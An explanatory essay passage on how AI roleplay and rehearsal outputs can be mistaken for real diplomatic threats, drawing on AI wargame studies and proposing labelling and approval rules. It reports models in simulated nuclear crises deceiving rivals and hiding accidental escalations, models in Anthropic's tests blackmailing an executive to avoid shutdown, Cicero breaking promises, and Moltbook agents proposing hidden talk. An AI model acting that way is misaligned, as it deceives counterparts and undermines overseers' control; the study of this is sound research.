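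However, the Surinamese crews had boats beside the rig when they spoke, and the rig left. If a chatbot makes a statement while no ships are moving, and a minister phones within the hour to disown it, a reasonable government has little reason to think that the state is ready to fight. No international court has ruled on such a case. The neighbour's claim would be strongest if the ministry welcomed the statement's effect and delayed the call.

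## Whether a model's threats predict its actions

A statement can be a good forecast of what a ministry will do even if it doesn't legally bind the ministry. The patrol-boat line was a poor forecast because the assistant had no part in naval policy. If the ministry also asked the assistant how to respond to a closure of the strait, or let it send orders to the navy, the neighbour would have good reason to study what the assistant writes, provided its threats help predict what it later recommends or does.

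### Words and deeds in a simulated nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, measured that connection by having language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. (This is the King's College London war game that Desmarais mentioned.) The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model did the following:

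1. It assessed the crisis, its rival's honesty and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It announced what it would do (the signal) and separately chose what it would actually do (the action).

Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital. Payne gave each option a score that the models couldn't see. A diplomatic protest scored 3, all-out conventional war 100, a first battlefield nuclear strike 450 and the attack on the capital 1,000. He counted an action as matching its signal if their scores were within 50 points of each other.

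| Model | Action matched signal | Went further than announced | Did less than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% |

Payne reports that announcements matched actions about 70% of the time overall, though his three figures average 66%. A rival that assumed every announcement was accurate would have been right about two times in three.

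Claude's actions matched its signals far more often at low stakes than at high stakes. When its action scored below 200, it matched the signal 84% of the time. It went beyond the signal 70% of the time when the action scored between 200 and 500, and 60% of the time above 500. In one game against GPT-5.2, Claude announced that it would move battlefield nuclear weapons forward, then targeted major cities and demanded surrender. Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes so that it could exploit that trust later.

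The scoring may account for part of this pattern. The options low on the ladder are about ten points apart, so a model could announce border incursions (50), bomb bases deep inside its rival's territory (90) and still be scored as a match. Most of the nuclear options are at least 75 points below the next one up, so going even one step beyond what was announced counts as a mismatch.

Payne also sorted Claude's turns by what it did, whereas a rival wants to predict what Claude will do from what it said. Suppose a model makes 100 mild announcements, keeps to 90 of them and follows the other 10 with nuclear strikes. It also announces four nuclear strikes and carries them out. Ten of its 14 strikes, or 71%, went beyond what it had announced, even though 90% of its mild announcements were accurate. A rival would still be unwise to relax, because one in ten mild announcements was followed by a nuclear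 strike.

Claude's most serious threats, by contrast, overstated what it did. It threatened the rival's cities in 64% of its games but never attacked them. A rival would have been wrong to treat Claude's ordinary announcements as the most it would do, or to expect it to carry out its threat to destroy cities.

The announcements also differed from ordinary threats because a rival saw each one only after the turn was over, alongside the action. They could affect a model's reputation but not the rival's move that turn. Conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that") were closer to ordinary threats, since the rival could respond on the next turn. Payne counted 285 of these, and the rival stepped down after 77 of them, or 27%. He concludes that such threats usually failed, but he doesn't report how often rivals stepped down without being threatened, so we can't tell from this figure whether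 the threats helped.

Summaries of Payne's study are less precise than the paper about how often rivals backed down after nuclear moves. The paper's main text gives 25% for all nuclear-level actions, including alerts, and 18% for actual nuclear use, while an appendix gives 14% for use. Payne's summary for general readers, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both give 25% as the rate after a nuclear strike.

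GPT-5.2's record in one kind of game was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In games without a deadline it was restrained, with an average action of 78, and it lost to both of the other models. With a deadline, its average rose to 200 and it won 75% of its games.

In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On the next turn it announced a campaign of nuclear strikes and carried it out. Gemini hadn't yet seen the second announcement when it predicted a conventional mobilisation, based on GPT-5.2's "say-do" gaps. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for bluffing, but its last announcement matched what it did.

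### How rivals read accidents

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even an alert, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action one to three steps more violent. The chance was higher if the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as high. The program revealed the accident only to the side that had it, and the rival saw just the harsher action.

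Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on a total of 46 turns. They caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks, since it had chosen a less extreme action each time. Gemini was the only model to choose such an attack deliberately.

The appendices include rivals' interpretations of these accidents. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "low reliability of immediate signaling" and a consistent bias towards escalation. After another, Gemini wrote that Claude was willing to break international norms to avoid looking weak. Neither passage mentions the possibility of an accident. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances.

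His evidence is a few quoted passages, with no count of how often rivals did consider an accident. A rough calculation suggests that accidents weren't rare compared with deliberate deception, so a rival that saw its opponent go further than announced should have taken the possibility of an accident seriously. The models took about 650 actions, and about 105 of these went at least 50 points beyond the signal. If those 105 include the accidents, up to 44% of them were accidental. If they don't, the share is still as high as 30%.

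Payne's instructions prompted the side that had the accident to consider explaining it, but no model told its rival that an escalation was unintended. Some planned to benefit from the accident. Claude wrote that its accident might "provide cover" for deliberate nuclear posturing, and Gemini planned to use its new reputation as a madman to secure the territory it had gained.

If a ministry's software sent a neighbouring country a harsher message than officials had chosen, the ministry would also be tempted to keep quiet about it, especially if the neighbour backed down. If it did keep quiet, the neighbour would reasonably treat the message as policy.

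### What the games can't settle

Payne acknowledges that 21 games is a small sample, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that the scenarios were extreme and that Payne didn't use the companies' top-tier models. In one scenario, both players were told that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that chose nuclear weapons was partly following its briefing. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were also all in English, and models may respond differently in other languages.

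A smaller experiment shows how much a study's design can affect what the models do. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even when one side received extra battlefield nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

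In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) had blamed the models' training text, which contains far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives matter more. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* reports other AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

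Choices in any of these games also differ from real decisions. An "action" in Payne's simulation was a choice from a list, so he compared two pieces of text that the same model wrote while playing the same role. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch. That is probably right, but it doesn't cover a model that advises the people who decide. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use open-ended AI wargames to inform plans or policy without a documented safety case that others can audit. In such games, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. Matlin would use the games only to stress-test models that might influence decisions.

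### Earlier wargames and a Diplomacy player

The best-known earlier wargame is a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. Eight AI agents each played a country in a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 options, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). All five language models tested showed some escalation, often in ways that were hard to predict. According to Stanford HAI, the most escalatory model was the only one that hadn't gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

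Payne's results for GPT-5.2 suggest that such training has some effect in a crisis but doesn't make models safe. He thinks the training probably explains the model's restraint, and that a deadline could overcome that restraint.

Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. An early version of the paper, *Human vs. Machine*, found both "considerable agreement" and significant differences between the models and the experts. Payne's summary mentions only the differences, chiefly that the models were more aggressive. If a model mostly agrees with experts, its advice will usually look sensible, so officials may not notice when it differs from an expert's.

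Cicero, a system that Meta's researchers presented in 2022, shows that tying a system's messages to its plans isn't enough to make its promises reliable. It played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate privately and then all move at once, at a human level. Its designers based its messages on the moves it was planning, so the messages were meant to reflect its intentions at the time. But Peter Park and colleagues later described a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised England its support. Even a message that was accurate when sent could become false if Cicero's plan changed before the next move.

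### Threats that a machine would carry out

A counterpart might take a threat more seriously if a computer, rather than a leader, would decide whether to carry it out. A leader who has threatened nuclear war has strong reasons to back down when the time comes, but a computer has none unless somebody programs it to back down. Leaders can therefore commit themselves to a threat by handing the decision to a computer. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this idea on two samples of the British public and on 117 members of the UK Parliament.

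The participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin vaguely warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In the second, he explicitly threatens a nuclear strike if NATO does, and keeps the final decision for himself. In the third, he makes the same threat but announces that an AI system will launch the strike automatically.

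Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 members of the public how likely a nuclear strike was. Respondents' estimates were 12 percentage points higher when the launch was automatic than when Putin would decide, and the share who strongly opposed defying Putin rose from 11% to 20%. Some of the wording had stressed that "a computer—rather than Putin" would have the last word. The researchers removed it for a second sample of about 1,060 people, who still found the automated threat more credible but weren't clearly less willing to defy it.

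The politicians' answers were more puzzling. They put the chance of a strike at about 39% for both explicit threats, so automation made no real difference to credibility. Yet their support for defying Putin was about 9 percentage points lower when the launch was automatic. By the reasoning in the earlier escort example, equal chances of the same disaster should lead to equal caution. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system, or may have thought that giving way to an automatic threat would be easier to explain to voters.

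These results don't show that a rehearsed threat is more credible just because a machine wrote it. In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was switched on. A neighbour that reads the patrol-boat line has no such confirmation, and the assistant controls no weapons. The findings would apply if the neighbour wrongly believed that the ministry had connected its assistant to the navy's guns. It might then take the rehearsal as evidence of how the system would respond to a closure.

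### When "it was only roleplay" is the mistake

Readers can also err by dismissing everything a model writes as an act. The most discussed evidence comes from tests that Anthropic published in 2025. In one test, each model managed email for an invented company and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models wrote to him threatening to expose the affair, and in one version of the test Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs.

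In a report partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic found at least some willingness to do such harm in models from every major developer it tested. It attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning", not confusion, but said it knew of no such case outside a test.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reviews research on whether AI systems secretly scheme against people, including the blackmail test, and compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers raised chimpanzees almost as their own children and reported the animals' most impressive signs, such as Washoe's "water bird" for a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every exchange between his chimpanzee, Nim, and Nim's trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising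 it, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange.

"Lessons from a Chimp" argues that research on AI scheming, like earlier research on ape language, relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions and describes its subjects in terms that suit human minds. The blackmail test is open to this criticism. Its story contains a deadline, a secret and an email account, which make blackmail easy to predict as the next event. A model that has learned from many stories might write the threat because it fits the plot, just as the chimpanzee Nim made the signs that his trainers were unwittingly prompting.

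When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If the threats were just a response to an obvious story, one would expect more of them when the model identified the scenario as fiction. But this isn't decisive, because the model could have been playing a character who believes the danger is real, and saying so could be part of the role.

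Summerfield and colleagues leave open the possibility of scheming, but they distinguish a system's capability to do something from its propensity, or tendency to do it without instructions. The blackmail test is good evidence of capability, because the models found the secret and used it to write a usable threat. It is weaker evidence of propensity, because Anthropic built the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid being replaced.

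The dispute matters less to the person who receives such an email than to researchers because, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledged, a model that plays a part with real tools can do real harm. For example, if an assistant with access to the navy's dispatch system plays an angry minister and sends the order in character, the boats will leave port.

A counterpart should therefore ask what the system is connected to and whether a person must approve its actions. The assistant in the rehearsal could only return text to the official at her desk, so "it was only roleplay" is a good answer to the neighbour's worry. If the assistant could also send orders without her approval, "it was only roleplay" would describe a malfunction that might happen again.

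### Moltbook

The two mistakes occurred together in early 2026 on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, which are models that can take actions as well as answer questions. By 2 February it reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). People shared screenshots of agents announcing their freedom from humans or proposing to talk where people couldn't read their messages, and some commentators took these as signs that machines were starting to organise.

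The posts were poor evidence of a genuine plot, because readers couldn't tell who had written them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site where every participant is an AI agent, but *Let There Be Claws* notes that the site did little or nothing to verify whether a person or an agent was running an account. An exposed database also let anyone take control of any agent on the site, according to the headline of a news report that *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites. A manifesto might have come from a person typing it, a person telling an agent to write it, or an agent imitating science fiction. Each was far more likely than a genuine plot and would have produced much the same text.

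*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reprints a post mocking the manifestos in which agents declared their freedom. According to the post, agents always seemed to do this "during your human's off-hours", at three in the morning or at weekends, because they had nothing else to do then. People writing the manifestos in their spare time would have produced the same pattern.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether the agents were socialising or putting on an "as-if performance". One of its two explanations is that they were producing a thin imitation of how people behave online.

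Even so, the site posed real risks. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that can give a model access to its owner's files and email. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a study of these agents sharing risky instructions with one another. An agent that followed such an instruction could have leaked its owner's passwords, even if the post containing it looked like ordinary technical advice. Someone who judged posts by how threatening they sounded would have overlooked advice like this while worrying about the manifestos.

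## Rules for marking and separating unserious output

If the page had carried a one-word label at the top, the neighbour would have known that the patrol-boat line came from a rehearsal. An institution can't count on busy staff to add the label every time, so it needs rules or software that don't depend on their memory. Armed forces, governments and AI developers already have such rules for drills, test messages and official statements. Some keep the text from reaching the counterpart, some ensure it stays marked as hypothetical or playful, and some affect what the counterpart concludes. The deployer has little control over what the counterpart then does.

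### Marking the text

Armed forces commonly put the word "exercise" in practice messages so that anyone who picks one up knows the invasion it describes isn't happening. Similarly, a ministry's AI assistant could print "REHEARSAL" above every reply in a practice session. The label is meant to block the second step of the argument for concern, in which a reply is separated from the context that showed it was practice.

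A mark fails when someone separates it from the text. The recording in Hawaii had "exercise" only at its beginning and end, and a screenshot can just as easily leave out a banner at the top of a chat. A partial remedy is to mark every paragraph, as American classified documents do, so that someone who copies one paragraph still knows how to handle it. Each paragraph of a rehearsal transcript could be marked "(R)".

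A stronger form of marking puts the hypothetical into the sentence itself: "In the rehearsal, the minister threatens to sink the patrol boats if the strait closes." Anyone who quotes the full sentence also quotes the words that mark it as a rehearsal. But an official practising her response needs to hear the threat spoken directly. A tool could show her the minister's own words during the session and switch to the marked version whenever she copies or saves them. She could still photograph the screen, and a colleague who summarises the transcript could still leave out "in the rehearsal".

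Invented country names are harder to drop by accident. Payne's simulated crises used invented nuclear powers, and armies do the same in exercises. In 2017 Russia and Belarus practised against three imaginary states, Veishnoria, Vesbaria and Lubenia. If a neighbouring country had found a threat to sink Lubenia's patrol boats, it would at least have questioned the unfamiliar name.

This wouldn't have helped with the original line, which says "you" and names no country. The tool would also have to make the minister use the invented name. Outsiders can also work out which countries the names stand for. Veishnoria lay in western Belarus on the exercise maps, and commentators soon matched the other two invented states with nearby NATO members. They knew it was an exercise but still drew conclusions about whom the planners had in mind, which an invented name does little to prevent. Invented names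 also make rehearsal less useful, since the assistant has read a lot about the real neighbour and nothing about Lubenia.

### Test messages with nothing to misread

The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 as a pair of teleprinter links. To test it, the Pentagon sent a message every even hour and the Soviets sent one every odd hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hot Line* (1985). The two sides had agreed to keep anything political or controversial out of the tests. The Pentagon sent an essay on chili and the rules of golf, which were a good test for the Soviet translators because the Soviets didn't play golf. Moscow sent an account of 17th-century Russian hairstyles.

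The first American message on the Washington-Moscow hotline was the typing-practice sentence about the quick brown fox, and the Soviets replied with a poetic description of the sun setting over Moscow, according to the Crypto Museum. In a story often told about the hotline, the Soviet operators later asked what the fox meant. If the story is true, the message puzzled the operators without alarming them, as a test message should if it is misunderstood.

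Harmless texts prevent the first step because they contain no threat. They also remain harmless out of context, since an excerpt from the rules of golf is no more alarming than the whole. A suspicious reader might mistake a strange text for a code, but the hourly timetable and the agreement made that unlikely.

The hotline's designers chose print over speech partly because they feared that an angry or impatient voice might sound like a threat, but printed messages could still be misread. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the line in June 1967 to ask whether American forces had joined Israel's attack on Egypt, the US defence secretary thought he was saying, in effect, "If you want war, you'll get war." A test message about chili avoids this danger because of its subject.

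When a ministry only wants to know whether a system works, it can use test content that doesn't resemble a real message. For example, staff can have the assistant send a recipe to check that its drafts reach an embassy in the right format. But they need realistic content to practise an argument about the strait, just as NORAD needed data that looked like missiles to test its warning computers.

### Keeping rehearsal away from the outbox

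After its 1979 false alarm, NORAD built a facility to test software away from the live warning system. A ministry could likewise give its staff a rehearsal tool with no email, no shared folders and no connection to the software that drafts official notes. Rehearsal text would then reach official channels only if someone deliberately copied it there.

Keeping rehearsals on a system that holds nothing else also helps if a spy breaks in. A spy who finds a threat there can tell from its location that it is probably a rehearsal, which he couldn't do if he found it among the ordinary messages in an official's inbox.

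Separation is inconvenient, and it may drive staff to commercial tools, as slow service from headquarters drove Kruchoski's diplomats. The communications team he describes brainstorms and publishes in one workflow, which it would have to split. Software agents also need to be separated. If one agent plays the minister and another writes to embassies, giving them separate names does not help unless the first is also blocked from passing text to the second.

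**Release by a named official.** The Los Angeles Times describes how, when an American president wanted to send a hotline message, the Pentagon officer in charge locked the door and telephoned the White House to validate it. A ministry could require a named official to approve any text that threatens or promises something before its systems send it. This would have stopped the chatbot from promising an embassy that warships would stay out of the strait. A neighbour that knew about the rule could also ask who had signed a message, which is relevant to the third step.

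Deciding which texts need approval is hard because a forecast can have the same wording as a threat. The ministry could avoid that judgement by sending every statement about its own government's future actions to an approver. The workload might be bearable. American diplomats wrote about 6,300 cables a day in 2023. If one in 50 contained such a statement (a made-up share) and each took ten minutes to review, approval would take 21 hours of work a day, or about three people. The bigger danger is that the reviewers would tire and start approving statements without reading them.

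The rule also does little about the stray email, which nobody released and which the neighbour may trust more for that reason.

### Codes that show a statement is official

In May 2024 Ukraine's foreign ministry introduced Victoria Shi, an AI-generated figure, to read its statements on video. People would write and verify the words, and AI would produce only the visuals, according to Panorama.am's *Ukraine unveils world's first AI-generated foreign ministry spokesperson* (2024). Each genuine video had a QR code that led to the same statement in writing on the ministry's website. Viewers were to treat a video as fake if it had no code or the code led to another site, according to Ukrinform's *MFA Ukraine presents “digital spokesperson” for consular affairs*. According to the Ukrainian News Agency, the ministry has since stopped using the figure and described the project as a pilot.

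The ministry meant the codes to prevent forgery, but they also led viewers to a page of words it had chosen to publish. A rehearsal would have no such page, so a neighbour could tell from the missing code that the ministry hadn't adopted the line as its position.

Cropping does less harm when serious messages carry the mark than when unserious ones do. Cutting the code off a genuine statement makes it look less official, whereas cutting "REHEARSAL" off a practice threat makes it look more serious. Soldiers in Britain and other Commonwealth countries mark serious messages during exercises by saying "no duff" to report a real injury among the pretend ones.

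A code is good evidence only of a government's public positions. If the neighbour fears that the ministry is hiding a plan, the absence of a code won't reassure it, because a secret plan wouldn't carry one. The scheme also depends on the government never saying anything serious without a code, so a president who announces policy on the same account as his jokes would soon break it.

### What AI developers ask of their models

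Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document about how they should behave. The January 2026 version, *Claude’s Constitution*, applies its honesty rules only to sincere assertions, meaning first-person claims that something is true. Performative assertions, which "both speakers know" aren't direct expressions of the model's own views, don't break these rules. Examples include brainstorming, a persuasive essay and a role the user has asked for. The document treats some answers given within an assumed framework similarly. A model can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot, as long as the context makes that clear.

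By this standard the patrol-boat line is honest. The official asked for an angry minister, and she and the assistant both had the instruction that set up the pretence. But the neighbour was not one of the "speakers", and the definition doesn't cover people who read the words later without the instruction. A line like this can therefore mislead a foreign government even though the model broke no rule about honesty.

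Other parts of the document could fill some of the gap. Anthropic wants the model to weigh harm to third parties, and mentions that the model might add a caveat to a persuasive essay. A model following this advice might well question a request to paste the minister's lines into a letter to an embassy. But the passages on honesty don't require it to mark an ordinary rehearsal.

Businesses that build products on Claude can give it a persona, but they can't have it claim to be human when a user sincerely asks. A similar rule for threats would require the model to step out of its role when someone sincerely asks whether it means what it says. That would help an embassy talking directly to a ministry's chatbot, but not one that has only a forwarded email and can't ask the model.

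OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls "our formal framework for model behavior". The 2025 editions made honesty towards the user a default that the user could override, for instance by asking for a role-play, and treated deception of third parties separately, as a kind of harm. Here too, someone who reads the output later falls into a different category from the user. Both companies' rules cover what a model does in a conversation, but the framing that marks an output as hypothetical or playful mostly gets lost after the conversation ends.

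### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is the most developed law on labelling AI output. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) confirm that it has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires firms that supply AI systems to put machine-readable marks in the audio, images, video and text those systems generate. An amending regulation gave suppliers of systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to add these marks, and that grace period has now ended.

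Deployers have a separate duty to visibly label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. They must also visibly label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

These labels disclose that AI made something, whereas the neighbour wants to know whether anybody meant it.

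Article 50 has lighter rules for satire, but the deployer must still disclose that AI made it, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The European Commission (2026) interprets this exception strictly in its guidance. The satire must be evident to its audience, for example because it exaggerates or appears somewhere known for comedy. If the audience might not recognise it as satire, the ordinary labelling rules apply.

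Suppose the minister posts a realistic AI picture of the neighbour's patrol boats on the seabed. If he wants people to wonder whether it is a threat, he can hardly argue that the satire is evident, so he would need the full label. But the label would disclose only that AI made the picture, which everyone probably knew, so he could comply with the law and still leave people wondering.

The deployer's duty doesn't cover the rehearsal, because the European Commission doesn't count private correspondence or an organisation's internal texts as published. Article 2 of the Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a navy's own assistant wouldn't be covered even if the navy published the assistant's threats. The supplier's machine-readable mark could still apply to a foreign ministry's assistant, but it would do little to identify one pasted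 sentence. A mark stored in a file is lost when someone copies the words out, and software needs a longer passage to detect a mark hidden in the choice of words.

A translator's choice of pronoun can turn a forecast into a threat, but the European Commission lists AI translation among the minor alterations that need no machine-readable mark, because it assumes that translation leaves the meaning unchanged. Summaries do need a mark.

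Two details of the guidance would still be useful to a ministry writing its own rules. First, if people are likely to miss the beginning of something, the deployer should repeat the opening notice later where possible. This rule would have caught the fault in Hawaii's recording. Second, a human reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, not just quickly check the grammar, and a substantive AI edit after approval cancels the exemption. A ministry could adopt the same test for the official who releases threats and promises.

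The guidance is least helpful on forwarding. The European Commission doesn't expect deployers to account for third parties spreading a deepfake beyond its reasonably foreseeable audience. That is fair to a company with a newsletter, but diplomatic misreadings often begin when a message reaches someone the sender didn't expect to read it.

### What labels do to text without one

Labeling one text changes how people should read every unlabeled text. In the earlier example with common rehearsals and a 2% initial estimate, 1,000 ministries leaked 6 texts from real plans and 196 from rehearsals. Each text therefore had a 3% chance of coming from a real plan, below the 5% threshold for an alert.

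Now suppose that 90% of the rehearsal texts carry a label, and that 10% of the texts from real plans also carry one, because somebody mislabelled a draft or wanted to disguise it.

1. About 177 texts have a label, and 0.6 of them, on average, come from a real plan. A labelled text therefore has about a 0.3% chance of reflecting one.
2. The other 25 texts have no label, and 5.4 of them come from a real plan. An unlabelled text has about a 22% chance of reflecting one.

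For the official's rehearsal, losing its label on the way to the neighbour is worse than never having had labels at all. If the label is lost, the neighbour's estimate is 22% and it puts its navy on alert. If the ministries had never used labels, the estimate would have been 3% and the neighbour would have done nothing.

The neighbour still gains from the scheme as a whole. At the earlier values, a loss of 1 for each alert and 20 for each surprise attack, it would lose 120 without labels. With labels it loses 37, of which 25 comes from alerts and 12 from attacks it misses. But about 20 of its 25 alerts are against peaceful ministries, and it had no such alerts before the labels. If those alerts can start a clash, the reduction in losses may not justify the risk.

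The table shows how the number of mistaken alerts depends on how many rehearsals still have a label when the neighbour reads them. In every row but the first, 10% of the texts from real plans also have a label.

| Rehearsals that arrive with a label | Chance that an unlabelled text reflects a plan | Alert for unlabelled texts? | Mistaken alerts per 1,000 ministries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | No | 0 |
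| 40% | 4% | No | 0 |
| 60% | 6% | Yes | 78 |
| 90% | 22% | Yes | 20 |
| 99% | 73% | Yes | 2 |

Labelling only about half the rehearsals does the most damage, because the neighbour then has reason to suspect the unlabelled ones, and there are still many of them. Labelling nearly all rehearsals makes mistakes rare, but each one is very alarming.

These figures depend on the neighbour knowing how often labels go missing. Suppose ministries label 90% of their rehearsals, as before, but half of all labels are lost in screenshots and summaries. The neighbour would see about 113 unlabelled texts, and the right estimate for each would be 5%, about at the threshold. A neighbour that believed labels were never lost would use 22% instead. It would go on alert 113 times, 108 of them by mistake. A ministry should therefore find out how often its labels are lost in copying before it tells other governments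 to rely on them.

People seem to draw conclusions from a missing label. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made readers more likely to believe the false headlines without warnings. The study concerned news on social media and did not involve diplomats. The European labels could have a similar effect if people come to assume that a human wrote any unlabeled text, including private messages that the law does not cover.

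### Objections to the rules

A government that plans an attack could label its papers "rehearsal", much as the Soviet Union used exercises as cover before it invaded Czechoslovakia. On the figures above, the trick would help little in quiet times. Even if every text from a real plan had a label, a labelled text would have a 3.3% chance of reflecting one. Without labels the chance would be 3%, and the neighbour wouldn't have gone on alert then either. In a tense week, when the initial estimate is 4%, the chance for a labelled text would be 6.5%, so a neighbour that suspects the trick should go on alert despite the label.

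The ministry can make the trick harder by having software attach the label when a session starts and keep a record, so that nobody can add the label later. The trick can also fail because a captain who receives an order marked "rehearsal" may not carry it out. That protects the neighbour against disguised orders but not disguised discussions, and the neighbour should keep watching the harbour in any case.

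Other resistance will come from inside the government. A minister who likes menacing jokes doesn't want a rule that makes him sign a threat or drop it, and his staff can't easily impose one. He does have a selfish reason to accept labels on his officials' rehearsals, which would still leave him free to be vague on purpose. If neighbouring governments keep receiving threats he never chose to make, they will take the ones he did choose less seriously.

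People also stop reading warnings that appear everywhere. If the assistant adds "this may be hypothetical" to a table of visa fees, staff will soon ignore the phrase where it matters. This counts against marking every sentence, and against using one label for both "AI helped to write this" and "nobody means this". A separate mark on each paragraph of a rehearsal, and on nothing else, is probably about as much as readers will tolerate. General disclaimers haven't reliably protected companies in court either.

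A ministry could instead ban jokes and role-play on its systems. No rehearsal would then leak from them, but officials would lose the chance to test how a threat sounds, and how the other side might answer, before making a real one. Some would practise anyway on their own phones, without marks, records or separation. A narrower ban would forbid role-play only on assistants that can send messages. Officials would lose very little, because they can rehearse with an assistant that has no access to the embassy's inbox.

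## How to test whether outputs will be misread

To find out whether the "(R)" on a rehearsal paragraph works, a ministry has to ask people who don't already know what a rehearsal is, which rules out its own staff. In the proposed excerpt test, the ministry shows readers passages out of context and records whether they take them as serious. No government is known to have run this test on AI output, but researchers have tried most of its parts separately, usually on sarcasm.

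### The excerpt test

1. Staff give the assistant the kinds of instruction that real users give it, on subjects the ministry deals with, and collect jokes, roleplay and answers to hypotheticals. They keep each instruction as a record of what the output was for.
2. They add serious messages on the same subjects, including real threats and promises from old diplomatic notes, with the names changed.
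3. They cut every text to one sentence, one paragraph and a summary, using whatever software the ministry normally summarises with.
4. They translate each version into the languages that neighbouring governments use.
5. Readers who don't know the source see one version of each text. They say whether it is a threat, a promise or neither, and what they would do about it: nothing, ask, tell a superior or go on alert.
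6. Staff compare the answers with the records from step 1.

The records are necessary because outsiders can't reliably work out afterwards what a text was for. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, asked Twitter users for sarcastic and sincere tweets they had written, then had other people judge some of them. The majority verdict of three readers matched the writers' own labels with an F-score of 0.616. The F-score combines the share of sarcastic tweets that readers caught with the share of tweets they called sarcastic that really were, and a perfect match scores 1.

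Readers should misread a text more often when it has been cut. *Enhanced multimodal transformer framework for sarcasm detection* reports that one model classified 82% of texts correctly with context and 55% without it, when guessing would score 50%. *Reactive Supervision* (2020) suggests that sarcasm is easier to notice in longer texts, so a one-sentence version of a joke will probably mislead more readers than the full paragraph. Summaries are harder to predict because a short one may keep the words "in the exercise" while a long one drops them.

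Translation can remove a cue that a remark is sarcastic, even when every word is translated correctly. *The Register Gap* (2026) points out that in Nigeria, a switch from Standard English into Pidgin can itself mark sarcasm. If a translator renders both in the same formal French, that cue is lost.

The official who wrote the instruction can't stand in for readers when the ministry tests whether her rehearsal looks like a rehearsal, because she already knows it is one. *Lifting the curse of knowing* builds on experiments in which people who knew a speaker was being sarcastic overestimated how obvious this was to a listener who didn't. Her colleagues aren't a safe substitute either, since Kruger reports in *E-mail Etiquette* that misunderstandings were common even between people who knew each other.

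To compare marks, the ministry could borrow the design of *Sarcasm and emoticons*, in which 144 students read literal or sarcastic messages, some with a winking face or other device and some without. Each student saw each message in only one form, so nobody could recognise the plain version from having seen the marked one. The ministry's test would use "(R)", a banner and an invented country name instead of the winking face.

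Readers also need a written definition of a threat. *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) simulates a trading firm with language models and counts threats by matching a fixed list of phrases. Nobody has checked that list against human judgement. A similar list for the strait would catch "we will sink your patrol boats" but miss a veiled threat, such as a minister saying he fears for the boats' safety.

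### Two ways to misread

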